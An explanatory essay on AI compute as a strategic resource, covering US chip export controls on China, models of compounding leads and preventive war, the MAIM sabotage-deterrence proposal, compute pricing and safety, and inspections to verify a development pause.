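How long a country can stay ahead in AI depends partly on its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age, and argues that if AI can replace a skilled workforce, a nation's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. A government that believes this may see every chip its rival gets as its own loss.

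### Why compute is easy to divide

A chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, notes that serving customers, building stronger models and safety research also compete for the same chips within a company.

Two sides can split 100,000 chips in any proportion, count them, and sell or rent them to each other. A side that accepts fewer chips can take payment in money or in hours of use. The town that went without water in the earlier drought example could not use either form of payment.

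A small share may still be of little use. Suppose training a new model takes 60 units of compute running together, and the two sides have 100 between them. If they split the units equally, neither side can train the model. They could instead take turns using all 100, because the side that waits will still exist when its turn comes.

The total amount of compute also grows, doubling every six months in Gan's scenario. If it rises from 100 units to 200, a leader can go from 80 units to 120 while its share falls from 80 to 60 per cent. But factories and power stations take time to build, so a side that loses its supplier can't replace it quickly.

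Chips also lose value fast. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described the chip as one generation behind Nvidia's best. By November 2026 it was two generations behind, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A side that seized its rival's data centres would soon own obsolete equipment, so a steady supply of new chips matters more than existing stock.

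### When a lead compounds

Compute is harder to share if it helps its owner gain more power. AI can speed up AI research, and a company with better AI can earn more money to buy chips. If compute has this effect, it resembles the strategic territory in Fearon's models, which is risky to concede.

Suppose A has 60 units of compute and B has 40. If capability grows in proportion to compute and both sides expand by 50 per cent a year, A's share stays at 60 per cent. Now suppose that better AI helps each side expand, so that its yearly growth rate equals its share of the total. In the first year A grows by 60 per cent and B by 40 per cent. This raises A's share, and so A grows even faster the next year:

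| Year | A's share if both grow equally | A's share if a lead compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | 60% | 78% |
| 5 | 60% | 83% |

Suppose each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of compute, and each side loses 10 per cent of the prize by fighting. If the shares are steady, B always has 40 per cent of the compute and can expect 40 − 10 = 30 per cent of the prize from fighting, so A has to offer it at least that much to avoid a conflict. If A's lead compounds, B's share falls to 17 per cent after five years, and it can then expect only 17 − 10 = 7 per cent. B therefore has a reason to fight early, even though its own compute is growing every year.

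A could remove that reason by sharing its growth. After one year A has 96 units and B has 56. If A gives B 4.8 units (5 per cent of A's total), the split returns to 60–40, and giving 5 per cent every year keeps it there. If A missed a transfer, its share would rise only to 63 per cent, so B would still have time to respond. B might not have time if a breakthrough multiplied A's capability within a few months.

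It isn't clear that real leads compound like this. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, or learning from the leader's advances. Quadrupling compute also only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability, so a side with 60 units would work about 22 per cent faster than one with 40, instead of 50 per cent.

On the other hand, as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, research in the scenario becomes ten times as productive. These figures are assumptions or follow from assumptions, so we can't use them to determine which effect will be stronger.

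### What China can buy

Nvidia is the world's leading supplier of AI chips. In November 2026 it forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips, so both the United States and China have an interest in what happens to Taiwan.

China is also expanding its own chip industry. Huawei makes AI chips, and CXMT aims to supply 30 per cent of the market for DRAM, a common type of memory chip, by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

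The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In October 2023, it extended the restrictions to chips exported to other countries for Chinese-owned companies. But the 2023 rule didn't expressly cover renting chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them.

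American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration said in May that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

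The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, put this into effect in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously refused licences by default, but from 15 January 2026 they considered each application for chips of this class on its merits. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

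The January rule also limited sales of each product to China to half the number shipped to American customers. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000. In effect, the rule capped China's share of the two countries' combined purchases of these older chips at a third. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

In November the government turned to regulating chip rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet certain reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale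 have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation chips can do, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

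The day after the government released the rule, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping even the chips it had permission to sell in China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, and gave no reason for stopping.

### Does denying a rival chips preserve a lead?

Chinese companies have tried hard to get around the controls, which is the best evidence that the controls matter. They would have had little reason to rent American chips abroad if Chinese ones were nearly as good. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

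The same evidence shows that the controls are not fully effective. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware reports that advanced Nvidia chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

Even controls that let some compute through may slow a rival. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader.

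Denying a rival chips can also lead it to make its own. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and Tom's Hardware reports that American officials allowed H200 sales partly to slow this effort. But Chinese regulators responded by considering a rule that would require companies importing American chips to buy Chinese ones too. So selling chips to China may not keep it dependent on American chips either.

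Suppose imports would give B 40 units of compute that grow by 40 per cent a year. If A refuses to sell, B starts with only 30, but invests more in its own factories and grows by 60 per cent a year:

| Year | B's compute with imports | B's compute without imports |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 56 | 48 |
| 2 | 78 | 77 |
| 3 | 110 | 123 |

Denial helps A for about two years and then backfires. A government that expects AI to settle the contest soon therefore has more reason to restrict exports than one that expects a long competition. If B's own chips improved more slowly, denial would help A for longer.

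Denial may also make B more willing to fight, because B would have less time to act before its position became hopeless. In the example of a compounding lead, taking away a quarter of B's compute at the start raises A's share to 67 per cent, about the share A would otherwise have reached two years later.

So far China has responded to the controls with protests and economic measures. After the November rule, its foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect China's interests. The American oil embargo before Japan's attack in 1941 shows that denying a rival a vital resource can be dangerous. But Japan depended on that oil, while China can make its own chips, even if they are worse. This makes the controls less effective, but it also gives China less reason to do something desperate.

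### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

Both of Fearon's main explanations of war could apply to advanced AI. Satellites can show how big a data centre is, but not which algorithms are running inside or how capable the resulting AI will be. Capability is even harder to judge when companies keep their best models for internal use. Spies may uncover some of this information, but two governments could still disagree about who was ahead and fail to agree on terms.

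The commitment problem may be worse. Suppose a country is about to build a superintelligence that would give it a decisive military advantage. It could promise to respect other countries' independence and share the new wealth. The other countries would probably prefer this to war if they were sure it would keep its promise. But once it had the advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise.

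Suppose attacking now is worth 20 to a rival, while not attacking is worth 50 if the leader keeps its promise and nothing if the leader breaks it. The rival should attack unless it thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the leader will keep its promise. It may object only to depending on the leader's goodwill, not to the technology itself.

People often call such an attack pre-emptive, though in the terms used earlier it would be preventive. The argument holds only if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage.

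More openness about AI capabilities might prevent a war caused by private information. But it could also start one if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than expected.

Speculative answers to the commitment problem include lie detectors that show whether leaders mean what they promise, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. But a sincere leader could later change their mind, and a country might be able to retrain an AI system it controlled.

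### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could prevent any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might secretly interfere with its training, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

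Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have reason to sabotage a state's AI project whether or not it was likely to succeed. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. They believe that states are already close to a situation where rivals would sabotage such a project, because doing so is fairly easy.

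MAIM addresses the commitment problem by relying on the threat of sabotage rather than a promise of restraint. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100, restraint on both sides is worth 50 to each, and a state whose project is sabotaged gets 20. A bid is then worth less on average than mutual restraint if sabotage has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of working.

The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose it gets nothing if the bid succeeds. If it sabotages the project, it gets 40, unless the two countries end up at war, which would cost it 300. Assume also that the sabotage would work. The rival should go ahead only if the risk of war is below about 12 per cent:

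| Method | Risk of war | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 5% | 23 |
| Missile strike | 30% | −62 |
| Do nothing | None | 0 |

The threat of a cyberattack is believable here, but not that of a missile strike. But if domination by the other side had a payoff of −200, even a missile strike would be better than doing nothing.

*Against racing to AGI* considers deterrence promising, partly because it would slow both sides down, but raises three objections. Sabotage could escalate into a wider military conflict. It would probably only delay progress in AI. And if states protected their projects well enough against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

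MAIM works only while each side's data centres remain vulnerable, whereas nuclear deterrence works best when each side's weapons can survive an attack. But every state has good reasons to protect its data centres, if only against criminals and spies, and doing so might look like preparing a bid for dominance.

States would also have to agree on what counts as such a bid. If AI improves gradually, there may be no obvious moment to act, and a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside the data centres. They accept that setting thresholds and monitoring rivals are hard problems with no purely technical solution.

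### Would more expensive compute make AI safer?

Governments can also affect the race by changing the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals raises a developer's chance of winning, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all the developers.

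Each developer's safety level, s, is the odds that it avoids a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Safety depends on the compute spent on safety, Xs, and on performance, p:

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Performance depends in turn on the compute spent on it, Xp:

p = B × Xp^β

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

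If a developer buys c times as much compute for both purposes, its safety level is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the price of compute falls enough that the developer buys four times as much. If θ is 2, its safety level halves, and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80 to 67 per cent. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises from 80 to 85 per cent. For identical developers, a higher price therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

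Charging developers different prices has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if the developer receiving it is somewhat more careful than the others. Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically for many values but did not prove them in general.

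An export control works like a higher compute price for one side. In this model, it might ease the pressure on the leader and let it spend more on safety, or it might push the follower to neglect safety to keep up. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Compute prices can reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but they don't make rivals trust each other. The developers in the model can't attack one another, but states can. A subsidy large enough to make one state unbeatable could prevent accidents but give its rival a reason to start a preventive war.

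### Could inspectors verify a limit?

Rivals can inspect each other's chips more easily than each other's intentions. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Once AI has reached the level of top human experts, they pause development from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The countries train new models only in places the inspectors have checked.

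Inspections address the problem of private information by showing whether a rival is keeping its promise. They also help with the commitment problem if they expose cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

Gan's model shows how that time could run out. During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The later a country started cheating, the more compute it would have and the faster it would reach the frozen frontier. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months if it waited two years.

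Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month. Over 12 months they have a 93 per cent chance of catching it, but over six months only 74 per cent. To get back to 93 per cent, they would have to raise their monthly chance to 36 per cent. At some point, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than one of the countries gains from the agreement:

| Conditions in Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
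|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Plan A calls for a pause of 60 months, far longer than any of these. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs and a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspections would reveal military or commercial secrets. Still, the mechanism suggests that if the countries also stopped adding chips, a cheater would no longer gain compute each month, and inspectors would not have to work faster as the pause went on.

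Dividing compute equally makes verification harder. If the trailing country had as much compute as the leader, deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States might therefore want to keep its advantage in chips during a pause. China might refuse to sign an agreement that made its disadvantage permanent, unless it received something valuable in return.

Joint facilities could reduce what either side gains by cheating. Two countries could agree to train their most advanced models only in data centres they ran together, much as France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority. Each could see what the other was doing there, and neither would get a new model first.

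The country where a joint data centre stood could still seize it. If the partners split the chips equally between sites in both countries, each could seize only the half on its own soil. Those chips would soon become obsolete, so a country that could not make good replacements would gain little by taking them. A country that could make its own would need another reason to keep the agreement.
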